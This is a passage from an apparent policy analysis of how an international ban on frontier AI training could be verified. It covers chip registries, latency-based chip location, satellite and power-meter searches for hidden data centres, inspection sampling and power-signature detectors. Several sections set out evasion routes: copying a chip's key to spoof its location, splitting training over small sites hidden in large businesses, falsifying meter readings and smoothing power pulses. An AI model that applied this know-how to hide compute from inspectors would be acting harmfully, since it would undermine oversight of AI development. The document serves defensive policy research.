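Some of those 3.36 million chips belong to smaller companies whose names are known, and others may be in universities, with small cloud providers or still in their boxes. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. The lack of public evidence about who owns these chips does not suggest that anyone is hiding them, or that enough of them are in one place to train an AI model.

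Knowing who owns a chip does not always show where it is or who is using it. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that hold only about 15 percent of the world's frontier chips, or 3 million, though it looked just for large facilities. For more than 12 million other chips, researchers know which company owns them but not which buildings they are in. The owner may also be renting the chips to someone else.

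A government could do much better than Epoch AI by ordering Nvidia and its competitors to hand over their sales records. Those records would identify the first buyer of almost every chip but not whoever bought it next, and the alleged smugglers all relied on a first buyer who looked respectable.

### Registries and location checks

A chip registry would track each chip after its first sale. The manufacturer would enter the chip's serial number when it left the packaging plant, and every later owner would have to report a sale, a move or a breakdown. Inspectors could then visit a sample of sites and compare the chips there with the registry.

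Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that seven include a registry of chip locations. Only two include measures to detect illegal trade in chips. This seems a serious omission, because a registry contains only what owners choose to report, and smugglers won't report anything. The count of chips also has to be extremely accurate. If inspectors lost track of one in a thousand of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips, about 20,000 would be missing, roughly the number Parshall assumes for a two-year run of 10²⁷ FLOP.

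Engineers have proposed using the speed of light to locate chips. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. Since the number is random, the chip can't prepare its answer in advance.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. The signal has to travel to the chip and back, so a reply that takes *t* milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 150 × *t* km away. Light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of that speed, which gives a more realistic limit of 100 × *t* km.

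Suppose a company in Singapore says its chips are still there. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so a chip in Shenzhen would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, or 26 through fibre. If the reply arrives in 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 300 km and can't be in China.

A fast reply proves that the chip is close to the server, but a slow one may come from a distant chip or a congested network. Honest owners with poor connections would fail the test unless there was a server near them. The method also can't tell apart places that are close together, such as a town in northern Vietnam and one just across the Chinese border. Adding more servers narrows the area, but each one gives only a maximum distance.

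*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that extracting the secret key would defeat the system. Someone who had copied the key could leave a small computer in Singapore to respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen. Forwarding the signal to Shenzhen wouldn't work, because it would add the delay that the server is designed to detect. Chips therefore need better protection against tampering before anyone can rely on the system against a capable state.

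A smuggler with less skill could disconnect the chip. The server would get no reply, and the owner could say that the chip had broken or was in storage. A missing reply is useful only if someone investigates it, so BIS would still need more inspectors, but it could send them to check the chips that had stopped replying instead of choosing warehouses at random. A signed reply would also have been a better test than the inspections in the Super Micro case, because a replica server has no key to sign with.

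The Chip Security Act would require a system of this kind for advanced chips sent abroad. As drafted, it would allow inspections, statements from the company or location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). These methods are far from equivalent, because a company's statement is weak evidence if the company itself is smuggling the chips.

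The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers including Nvidia, told Congress in March 2026 that the requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill and worked with Nvidia on the technical questions, says the company's representatives told him privately that they could meet the requirements. Nvidia put nothing in writing and has not confirmed this. On 30 November, however, it announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for government audits. The objection that tracking is technically impossible therefore looks weak, at least when the aim is to catch ordinary smugglers.

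### Do the controls slow China down or help its chipmakers?

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia for more than thirty years, called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". On this view, the controls give Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers customers they could never have won from Nvidia. Those customers pay for research, the chips improve, and eventually China no longer needs American ones. Huang had an obvious commercial interest in this argument, but that doesn't make it wrong. By August 2026 James was reporting that Chinese chips had taken over the home market.

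The events of 2026 count against part of this argument. Washington relaxed its controls in January, but Nvidia's deliveries to Chinese companies were still negligible six months later, and when chips did arrive, Beijing limited how many could enter the mainland. This suggests that American controls were not the main barrier to sales. The Chinese government was protecting its own chipmakers from American competition, and it had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal by 2015, long before the controls began. The controls probably strengthened that policy, but lifting them now would not undo it.

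There is good evidence that the controls have made computing scarcer in China. Epoch AI attributes less than 6 percent of the world's frontier chips to China, although this leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smuggling also suggests scarcity, because people don't usually risk prison to supply something that their customers can buy at home. CNAS notes that American chips perform better than Chinese ones, have more mature software and are available in larger numbers. But in October, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched an Anthropic model from June on AISI's simulated networks, so the shortage seems to have delayed Chinese developers by months at most, at least in hacking.

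Both claims are therefore partly true. The controls restrict what China can train now, but they make it somewhat more likely that China will later have an industry that nobody else can restrict. The argument for restricting lithography machines is stronger than the one for restricting chips, because Huawei can replace an Nvidia chip with a worse one of its own, but no Chinese company sells a substitute for ASML's best machines.

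Losing this leverage would matter less for a ban than for a trade war, because inspectors could still count the chips China's factories produced if China let them in. Koopmanschap and Barten think that building a secret factory for frontier chips would be infeasible today, and that even a smaller one would be easier to find than the data centres it supplied.

### Controls that deny chips but don't reveal projects

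Export controls apply when a chip crosses a border or changes hands abroad. An American company that buys 20,000 chips in Texas and installs them there doesn't need an export licence, whatever it plans to train. Investigators would learn almost nothing from the controls about a covert project inside the United States or an allied country that can import chips freely.

Even abroad, the controls rely on information that they don't produce. Ansari points out that they depend on somebody being able to verify who is using a chip after its sale, notice when it goes to a third country and stop the wrong people from renting it. The November rule helps a little by requiring data centres to investigate who their large customers are and who owns them, and an inspectorate would find those records very useful.

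But the same rule may make some training harder to monitor. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to move training to China and use foreign data centres mainly for running finished models. A training run in a Malaysian data centre leaves records with a foreign company that has to stay on good terms with the US government if it wants more chips, whereas a run in China leaves them with the Chinese authorities. The shift would serve the aim of denying computing to a rival, since there are fewer good chips in China, but it would work against the aim of knowing who is training what.

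Export controls also give people a reason to hide chips that they could otherwise own openly. A Chinese company may be using smuggled H100s for customer service, but it can't admit to owning them. If the United States and China later agreed to a ban, that company would have to either declare its chips, which would expose its suppliers to prosecution, or keep them off the register. Negotiators would probably have to offer an amnesty for past smuggling, or the agreement would start with hundreds of thousands of undeclared chips.

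## Finding undeclared data centres

Undeclared chips still use electricity and turn almost all of it into heat, so inspectors can look for the power going in, the heat coming out, or the equipment that handles either. Their chances of finding a site depend mostly on how many chips it holds.

### From 100,000 chips to 100

A site with 100,000 H100s would be hard to overlook. At the rate Parshall assumes, it would draw about 160 MW, including cooling. Only about fifty industrial sites in the United States use that much power, and they belong to heavily documented industries such as oil refining and steelmaking. Epoch AI already finds large data centres in satellite images by their cooling equipment, which usually stands around the building or on its roof, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. It then uses the type of cooling and the number of units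 and fans to help estimate the site's power draw.

The table shows how these clues weaken as sites get smaller. The number of industrial sites comes from Parshall, and the rest from Koopmanschap and Barten, whose power figures exclude cooling.

| H100-equivalents | Power draw | Visible cooling equipment | Similar loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large arrays outside the building | About fifty US industrial sites |
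| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide, plus smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres, plus large hospitals and cold stores |
| 100 | 100 kW | A few ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, plus a great many other businesses |

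A data centre with 10,000 chips needs unusually large cooling equipment for the size of its building. The chips fit into about 2,000 square metres, roughly the size of a supermarket, but they need a type of cooling plant that is economical only above 5 to 10 MW. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building looks unusual from above.

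At 1,000 chips, a site's cooling equipment no longer looks unusual, because hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use the same chillers. A site with 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre shipping container and uses a type of air-conditioning unit found on 43 percent of American commercial buildings. Aircraft and drones can take closer images than satellites, but the images show the same ordinary exterior, and the flights need permission. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise have to be near the site, so they can be used to confirm a suspicion but not to search a whole country.

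Power records seem more useful than Koopmanschap and Barten suggest. They think these records fail in the same way, because a steady load of 100 kW is hard to pick out among millions of American businesses. But Parshall estimated from a federal survey that only 943,000 American commercial buildings average more than 25 kW, a quarter of that load, and very few of them use power as steadily as a training site would.

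### How good is the evidence for a 10 MW limit?

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find data centres above 10 MW but may miss smaller ones. Their evidence is a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. In its test, the program found every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW).

Four misses are weak evidence of where the limit is. A program that could find half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time. The test included nothing between 3.2 MW and 10 MW, so the limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many large sites the program found, and a perfect score on ten sites would mean much less than a perfect score on a thousand. They acknowledge that the 10 MW figure rests on a single analysis of public data, and that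 intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

But no one was trying to hide the program's targets. Koopmanschap and Barten don't think inspectors can rule out an actively concealed site with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, though they consider the larger one difficult to hide.

At Parshall's rate, a site just below the 10 MW limit with 10,000 H100s would complete about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in two years, 500 times what the draft treaty allows. Satellites could therefore help enforce a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP on training at a single site, but they would be nearly useless for enforcing the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

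### Could a state hide a data centre under the sea?

The sea would hide an underwater data centre and cool its chips. Microsoft kept a sealed capsule of 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and fewer than 1 percent of them failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. The Chinese company Highlander runs commercial capsules off Hainan. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could train a frontier model underwater with 100,000 H100-equivalents.

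Researchers found that power and cooling would not be a serious obstacle to a secret underwater data centre. It would need 150 to 200 MW, and submarine cables already carry far more. It would also need 75 to 100 capsules of 2 MW each, and outsiders have not verified the operation of any capsule that large.

A data centre on the seabed would be much harder to maintain than one on land. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour. Many repairs involve unplugging a part, cleaning it and putting it back, which nobody can do inside a sealed capsule underwater. A rich state could install a lot of spare equipment instead, but the project would still cost far more and take far longer than one on land.

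Once the capsules were running, inspectors would struggle to find them. In most coastal waters, the waste heat would warm the surface by less than the natural variation in temperature, though in a lake or sheltered inlet the rise could be between 0.7 and 2.4 °C. The transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, which a listening device might pick up from 5 to 20 km away. But a device that close would usually have to be inside the country's territorial waters, and ships, wind farms and pumping stations make the same sound.

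Inspectors would have a better chance of detecting a data centre powered by submarine cable while the cable is being laid. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the heavy power cables that a large data centre would need. These ships carry transponders, and radar satellites can help identify a ship whose transponder is off. This monitoring would miss a cable laid before the agreement began, but repair ships would probably have to return to it repeatedly, and inspectors could track those.

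Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would more likely hide an undeclared data centre underground or in an ordinary-looking industrial building, where technicians can reach the machines. Their argument is convincing, so inspectors should spend most of their effort searching on land.

### How many chips would stay hidden?

A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose colleagues drafted the treaty, guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring. Some owners might hide chips before the agreement starts, and others might buy large numbers of gaming chips and adapt them, though that would be easy to notice. The number of unmonitored chips should fall over time as chips wear out and the search continues.

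The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has made estimates for a proposed agreement between the United States and China. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports that the group expects the two governments to locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. The group also estimated how much computing China could divert before the United States had unambiguous evidence of cheating, assuming that China began a year before the agreement and the United States searched competently. A reader's comment on the group's *Plan A* research agenda quotes an 80 percent confidence interval of 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing. The median was 1.5 million H100-equivalents. A reply adds that this figure doesn't yet allow for detection, so it describes only what a secret project might start with.

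That median is three times the top of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's range, but the two groups disagree less than this suggests, because the AI Futures Project is describing a future with several times today's computing. If 1.5 million H100-equivalents are at most 1.4 percent of the world's computing, the total must be more than 107 million. Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million frontier chips, and the project's percentages of that count give about 20,000 to 280,000 hidden chips, which is well inside the institute's range.

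This agreement only weakly supports either estimate. Nobody has tested the estimates by hiding chips and sending inspectors to look for them. The AI Futures Project says that its uncertainty is substantial and that members of its team had different intuitions.

Both groups think the world could tolerate a leak of this size. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with 1.5 percent of the world's computing would take more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Its best guess is that a tenfold cut in computing makes that process about six times slower.

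The AI Futures Project's plan lets legal developers keep adding chips, so a hidden project falls further behind every year. If a ban froze legal development instead, only the hidden project would advance, and even slow progress might be enough. Even 10,000 hidden chips, the lowest guess, would allow a training run 500 times larger than the draft treaty's limit if one group controlled them all.

### Training spread over many sites

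A group training a model in secret wouldn't have to keep its chips together. In distributed training, each site works on its own copy of the model and only occasionally exchanges its changes with the others. A satellite that can find a 10 MW building doesn't help if the same work is spread across a hundred small sites.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* concludes that sites too small to need registration could together exceed the proposed limits on training, at a cost that rises with the size of the run. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the largest decentralised run so far was about 0.1 percent the size of a frontier run, and even that run used specialised AI chips. Home computers are a much smaller worry. The AI Futures Project estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could recruit in secret.

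### What a small site looks like to an electricity company

Parshall's study considers the hardest case, in which every site holds only 16 H100s, the most that the draft treaty would let anyone keep unregistered. Each site uses about 26 kW with cooling, as much electricity as 20 average American households.

That more or less rules out private homes. One site would take at least half the capacity of a typical residential transformer and would probably need a second air conditioner running all year.

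A business with its own meter is more plausible, but a training site's power use is unusually steady. Electricity companies calculate a customer's *load factor* by dividing average use by peak use. Most businesses close at night, so theirs is around 0.5. A training site that runs day and night has a load factor close to 1. Parshall looked at 796 measured buildings that averaged more than 50 kW and found only six with a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. If that share held for all 943,000 American commercial buildings above 25 kW, about 7,000 would look suspicious, few enough for inspectors to visit every one. The sample wasn't representative, though, and the true number is probably far smaller, judging by a national model of building energy use. An operator who shut down at night to look normal would lose half the computing.

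An undeclared data centre is harder to find if it shares a meter with a much larger business. Parshall assumes that nobody would notice the extra load if it were less than a fifth of what the business already used. On that assumption, about 235,000 American sites use enough electricity to hide 16 chips. Meter readings can't show which of them are hiding chips, so inspectors would have to visit.

### How many visits would it take?

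Inspectors don't have to find every site to discover a distributed project. Suppose the project uses *k* sites hidden among *N* possible hosts, and inspectors visit *n* hosts at random without going back to any of them. Each hidden site escapes with probability 1 − *n*/*N*, so all of them escape with probability of about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*k*. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, that has to equal 0.05, which gives

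*n* = *N* × (1 − 0.05^(1/*k*))

Parshall estimates that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 131 sites of 16 chips each to finish within the two-year search window. With *N* = 235,000 hosts and *k* = 131 sites, 0.05^(1/131) is about 0.977, so inspectors would have to visit 2.3 percent of the hosts, or about 5,300 over two years. For comparison, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration makes about 30,000 inspections a year.

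Smaller runs are much harder to find because they use fewer sites. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs only 13. To have a 95 percent chance of visiting at least one of them, inspectors would have to visit 20.6 percent of the hosts (1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.206), or about 48,400 in two years. That is nine times as many visits as for a run ten times larger.

These figures assume that inspectors know how large the hidden sites are. In Parshall's worst case, inspectors do not know this, and small sites can also be hidden in very large businesses. The table gives the number of visits a year needed for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one site.

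| Training run (FLOP) | Sites of 16 chips | Visits a year, size known | Visits a year, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 13 | 24,100 | 40,000 |
| 10²⁶ | 131 | 2,650 | 6,750 |
| 10²⁷ | 1,313 | 270 | 800 |

Raising the chance of success from 95 to 99 percent increases the worst-case numbers to about 53,000, 9,800 and 1,200. Larger sites wouldn't help the evader much. A site with 2,000 chips draws 3.3 MW, and fewer than a thousand American businesses could add that much load without it standing out. Inspectors could visit nearly all of these businesses in two years.

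Parshall doesn't apply the formula to the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. A run of that size needs about 20 H100s for two years, or two small sites. With *k* = 2, the formula implies that inspectors would have to visit about 182,000 hosts, or 91,000 a year, which is three times as many as OSHA manages. Random visits could therefore enforce a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP fairly cheaply, but not the treaty's limit.

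Inspectors might also visit a hidden site and fail to recognise it. If they recognise such sites only half the time, they need twice as many visits. The numbers also depend on electricity companies noticing every site that uses more than a fifth of its host's power. Parshall tested a very simple screen that flagged any meter whose monthly use rose by 20 percent and stayed up for six months. It missed between 17 and 26 percent of such sites, and allowing for these misses nearly doubles the number of visits. With both problems, finding a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 10,000 visits a year when inspectors know the size of the sites. That is still only a third of OSHA's total, so the method has some room for error at this scale.

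The 95 percent chance of finding a site applies to the full two years, so detection may come too late. Halfway through, the chance that inspectors have found one of the 131 sites is about 77 percent. In the remaining cases, they find the first site during the second year, when much of the training is complete, or never. Finding one site removes less than 1 percent of the project's chips, so it is mainly useful as a lead. Investigators can trace the equipment, the payments and the technician who looked after the site. Parshall expects each site to need about one repair visit a year, so even a careful project of this size needs one or two people who do little besides repairs, in addition to the electricians and building staff who might notice something.

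### Too many false alarms

Inspectors would do better to choose buildings using meter data than at random. The simple screen can help, but it also flagged 17 of 804 meters when no hidden site was present. At that rate, screening the 1.2 million American accounts large enough to supply a site would produce about 26,000 false leads. Inspectors could just about check them all in a year if they had as many staff as OSHA and did nothing else.

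Parshall also tested a more specific signal, the rise and fall in chips' power use with each step of training, which repeated every 10 to 16 seconds in the jobs tested. Parshall added recordings of real training jobs to recordings of the power supply at two Californian research campuses, then ran a detector on the combined data. The detector usually found the pattern on a single building's meter, but it became unreliable further up the grid, where ordinary changes in many buildings' power use drowned out the signal.

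The detector's settings allowed about one false alarm a day on each line. That would be tolerable for one suspicious building, but the United States has about 200,000 local supply lines, which would together produce about six million false alarms a month. Standard statistics don't solve this problem. A textbook test that should have raised about 0.1 false alarms in 120 hours raised at least 37, because it assumed that background noise stays the same from hour to hour.

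The pulse is therefore more useful for checking suspected sites than for finding new ones. An evader could buy equipment to smooth out the pulse, but this would use extra energy, and the site's steady, round-the-clock load would remain.

### Cannabis growers and cryptocurrency miners

Electricity companies have searched for hidden loads of this size before. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year, equal to 1.6 percent of sales by BC Hydro, the provincial utility. Parshall estimates from police records that the thefts involved some 4,000 sites, each using 20 to 40 kW. A 16-chip site uses 26 kW, which is within that range.

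BC Hydro installed smart meters and about 9,000 measuring points on its lines, so it could compare the power entering a line with the total on the customers' meters. If more went in than the meters recorded, somebody was stealing, and a crew went to look. The utility says its smart-meter programme cut theft by more than 80 percent. The meters themselves probably account for most of the drop, because theft had been falling since 2012 and BC Hydro only began adding the line measurements in late 2014.

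This precedent is encouraging, but an 80 percent cut still left about 170 gigawatt-hours of theft a year, enough to run roughly 750 sites of 16 chips each. That is nearly six times as many sites as Parshall's run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs. The result was good enough for BC Hydro, which was trying to save money, but it would not be for an inspectorate that has to stop every large run.

BC Hydro also had an advantage that AI inspectors would lack, because it was looking for stolen power. Comparing the power sent down a line with the power recorded by its meters reveals only power that nobody has paid for, so it would miss a training site if the site or its host pays the bill. Utilities look for theft because it costs them money, but they have no reason to investigate a customer who pays unless the law requires it.

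Cryptocurrency mining is in some ways a closer comparison, since miners also run racks of specialised chips day and night. In the Russian republic of Dagestan, engineers cut off the internet in two villages without warning and saw the electricity load fall by 3.2 MW, about as much as 900 mining machines use. Malaysia's national utility found illegal mining at more than 14,000 premises between 2020 and 2025.

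But a lot of mining survived these campaigns. Iran seized 240,000 machines in three years, and an official estimated that about 700,000 were still running. China ordered a nationwide crackdown in 2021, with the help of its state-owned grid company. University of Cambridge data showed China's share of Bitcoin mining falling almost to zero that August and returning to 22 percent in September. The researchers took this as a sign of significant underground activity.

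In one respect, a ban on AI training should be easier to enforce than China's ban on cryptocurrency mining. Thousands of people have a reason to mine because even one machine can earn money, but training a frontier model requires someone to gather hundreds or thousands of AI chips and keep them working together. Still, China's experience shows that controlling the grid doesn't guarantee success, even for a government that wants to enforce its own ban.

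### When the state controls the meters

Parshall's results all depend on meter readings that inspectors can trust and on sites that take their power from the grid. Parshall leaves off-grid power for later work. A private group that generated its own power would have to buy generators, fuel them and get rid of the extra heat they produce. All of this leaves traces, but the electricity company wouldn't see them. Koopmanschap and Barten add that policies encouraging data centres to generate their own power could make this look normal.

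A state that hides its own project can falsify the meter readings. Foreign inspectors could catch a clumsy forgery by comparing customers' meters with measurements further up the line, as BC Hydro did, but a government that controls the utility can alter both sets of figures. It also decides which buildings inspectors may enter. The inspectors would then have to rely on satellites and intelligence, which become unreliable for sites as small as around 10,000 chips, whereas the grid method looks for sites with 16. A state could therefore hope to hide a site about 600 times larger than those a cooperating government could search for at home.

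Some private groups are closer to states in this respect. A commenter on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's post asked how anyone would stop a Latin American drug cartel, which might have plenty of money and be able to attract disaffected researchers. The post's author replied that governments would try to keep chips and experts away from cartels, much as they try to keep dangerous weapons away from terrorists. That is probably the right approach, because electricity meter readings won't reveal a group that generates its own power where the police don't go.

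## Checking what declared data centres are running

Suppose a company declares a data centre with 20,000 H100s and says it uses them to answer customers' questions. An inspector can count the chips, but can't tell by looking whether they are training a forbidden model. The inspector has to establish that the declared work took place and that the chips did nothing else. But the company doesn't want the inspector to see its model weights, training data or code, which a competitor or a foreign government would want.

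Baker and colleagues separate checking that a company ran the calculations it declared from checking that it ran nothing else, because a method that works for one may be useless for the other. Repeating a calculation can confirm only the first. A power meter can show that the chips were busy all night, but not whether they were serving customers.

### Logging the work and re-running a sample

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out the scheme that many later proposals build on. It has four steps:

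1. Each chip's built-in software occasionally records a fingerprint of the weights in its memory.
2. The operator keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the weights at intermediate stages.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, read their logs and ask for the transcript that matches each fingerprint.
4. They re-run parts of the transcript on computers they trust, to check that it really produces those weights.

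The fingerprint, known as a hash, is a short string computed from the weights. Nobody can reconstruct the weights from it, but if the operator later produces a different file, its hash won't match. The transcript also shows how large the run was, so inspectors can compare the run's size with a limit in FLOP.

Inference doesn't change a model's weights, so a site that only serves customers should log the same few weight fingerprints repeatedly. A stream of new fingerprints would need an explanation.

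Inspectors can check a random sample of logs instead of reading every one. If a forbidden run used 1,000 of the 20,000 chips, checking about 60 chips at random would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. But a run at the draft treaty's limit could use as few as 20 chips, and inspectors would need about 2,800 checks for the same chance of finding one. Both figures assume that every chip involved saved a fingerprint during the run and that nobody altered the logs.

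Shavit presented the scheme as a list of engineering problems, some of which remain unsolved. Re-running part of a training run reproduces the original result only approximately, so inspectors have to allow for some difference. Baker and colleagues warn that a cheater might be able to forge results it never computed, and that catching this requires further tests. Many older chips also lack the security features needed for trustworthy logs.

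### Keeping the company's secrets

Re-running the work requires loading the company's real weights and data. Baker and colleagues suggest doing this in a small "trusted cluster" that both sides guard. The inspectors supply the chips and make sure nobody tampers with them. The company controls the doors and cables, searches people for storage devices as they leave, and lets out only the short answer both sides agreed to release, such as whether the results matched.

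In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a larger version in which rival states build and guard a neutral data centre together. A country would hand over hashes of its files as its chips worked, and later load the files themselves into the neutral centre. Software that both sides had examined would check that the files matched the hashes and test whether the work broke any rules, without showing either side the other's files.

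The inspectors' own equipment is also a risk to the company, because a meter could contain a hidden transmitter. Baker and colleagues recommend that the equipment have no internet connection and use simple, published designs that both sides examine. Each side could take apart a random sample of the devices. Harack and colleagues advise governments not to put AI chips next to secret military equipment, since they may one day want to let inspectors in, and keeping the two apart now would cost less than separating them later.

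### Network taps and features inside the chip

A network tap copies data as it passes along a cable. Inspectors could record a random sample of the traffic between servers and check whether it fits the declared work. Ideally, a tap would copy all traffic between individual chips, but the hardware that carries this traffic is often proprietary or packaged with the chips, so manufacturers would have to redesign it. A tap is also useless if the traffic is encrypted and the operator withholds the key.

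Monitoring the cables that leave the building is easier. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that captures all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. This would make it harder to send out the results of a forbidden run, though it would not directly prevent the run itself. It should also help against distributed training, because the sites have to exchange updates over those cables. It would not stop someone from carrying the finished weights out on a drive.

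Features built into the chip could reveal the most. A chip could sign a certificate stating which code and data it had used, and a stricter design would block forbidden work. But the operator physically holds the chip and has a strong motive to break into it. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. Manufacturers often can't repair such flaws in chips they have already sold, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

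Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters that record how many operations it performs. Ansari considers them the cheapest starting point but the weakest against an operator determined to cheat, because Nvidia designed them for finding faults and the operator can access them through the chip's own software. Ansari would aim for hardware that reveals tampering, since making tampering impossible is unrealistic. That seems right for an inspectorate, which can treat evidence of tampering as a reason to investigate.

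### What inspectors could use today

Inspectors could start visiting sites, counting chips and installing cameras almost immediately, according to MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report on verification. Checking what the chips compute will take longer. In July 2025, Harack and colleagues rated rules on data-centre computing as not verifiable at the time, but verifiable after five years of serious effort. They thought engineers could build and install devices outside the chip in as little as several months, far sooner than they could add new features inside it.

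Baker and colleagues, writing in the same month, also expected that the technical methods could be circumvented until researchers made substantial progress. They were more cautious about devices outside the chip, because precise checks might need one for every AI chip, or millions in all. Several months may be enough to design a good meter, but installing millions of them in countries that distrust each other seems likely to take longer. Miles Brundage co-wrote both reports, so their agreement on the main point is weaker evidence than if they had been written independently.

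### How much computing a power meter can miss

A meter on the power cable has the advantage that the operator doesn't control it. Inspectors could try to compare the energy a site used with the energy its declared work should have needed, but the energy per operation varies a great deal. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured it on Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, and found that the operations that used the most energy used about 25 times as much as those that used the least.

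The researchers then calculated how much hidden work a meter could fail to rule out, even if inspectors knew the declared work's number format. The worst case was 116 percent of the chip's capacity in the declared format. The figure can exceed 100 percent because the chip handles some simpler formats faster. A real cheat might not reach this ceiling, but in an actual test the researchers hid work worth 41 percent of the chip's capacity.

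Re-running the declared work to measure its energy use would lower the ceiling to 34 percent. Further assumptions about the hidden work and the state of the chip lower it to 5.9 percent. But inspectors would also need to know the chip's clock speed, and no independent way to measure it is ready for use. Without knowing the clock speed, the ceiling stays at about 100 percent.

Even 5.9 percent of a large site's capacity is a lot of computing power. If the figure held for a data centre with 100,000 H100s, the hidden share would equal 5,900 chips. At Parshall's rate, those chips could complete about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in two years, which is below the 10²⁷ limit in some proposals but 300 times the limit in the draft treaty.

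### The rhythm of training

The same three researchers had more success with the regular rise and fall in power use that Parshall also looked for on electricity lines. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results. Their power use falls by roughly 30 percent during each pause, and in a large training run the cycle repeats about once a second. Inference has no such regular cycle, because customers' requests arrive at all times and the servers keep reshuffling them.

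The power swings of a real training run drift in frequency, because every chip has to wait for the slowest one. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, therefore adapted a method that sonar operators use to follow a tone as its frequency drifts. Their program cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strongly the power swings at each frequency in each one. It then looks for a strong signal that persists from piece to piece without large jumps in frequency. If the signal scores higher than 99 percent of simulated recordings with no training run, the program raises an alarm.

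On simulated data, it caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. A simpler test that looked for a fixed frequency caught 98 percent when the beat was steady but only 23 percent when it drifted moderately.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With a one-second average, the detection rate fell to 32 percent, so ordinary smart meters are far too slow. But suitable meters are not unusual, and one at the site's main supply could monitor thousands of chips.

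### Setting the test for whole runs

With a 1 percent false-alarm rate per five-minute window, an innocent site would set off about three false alarms a day (288 windows × 0.01 = 2.88). If the windows were independent, 94 percent of innocent sites would have at least one a day. An inspectorate watching 1,000 such sites would get nearly 2,900 false alarms a day and would soon stop taking alarms seriously.

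A single suspicious window is poor evidence that a site has been training, so Kimpson and colleagues combine the windows into one running score. The score starts at 1, and each new window multiplies it by 1 / (2√*p*), where *p* is the share of innocent windows that look at least as suspicious.

| Share of innocent windows at least as suspicious (*p*) | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 |
| 25% | 1 |
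| 1% | 5 |
| 0.02% (1 in 5,001, the smallest possible value) | 35 |

The alarm goes off when the score passes 1,000. Each window at the 1 percent level multiplies the score by 5, so five in a row raise it to 3,125. Two windows of the most suspicious kind are enough to pass 1,000, so blatant training could trigger an alarm within ten minutes.

At an innocent site, the multiplier averages exactly 1, so ordinary windows cancel out the occasional suspicious one. The chance that the score ever reaches 1,000 is at most one in 1,000, however long the inspectors watch. With 1,000 innocent sites, they should expect about one false alarm. In the simulations, three of 2,000 innocent days produced an alarm, which is close to the intended rate. However, the guarantee requires the windows to be independent, and a real data centre might run the same odd load for weeks.

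### What hiding costs

Kimpson and colleagues tested eight ways of disguising training, across 46 settings. In 43 of them, the detector still caught at least 95 percent of five-minute windows. It also caught every window when the training run made up only a fifth of the site's AI load. But a fifth of 20,000 chips is 4,000, and nobody has shown that the method would detect the 20 chips needed to reach the draft treaty's limit.

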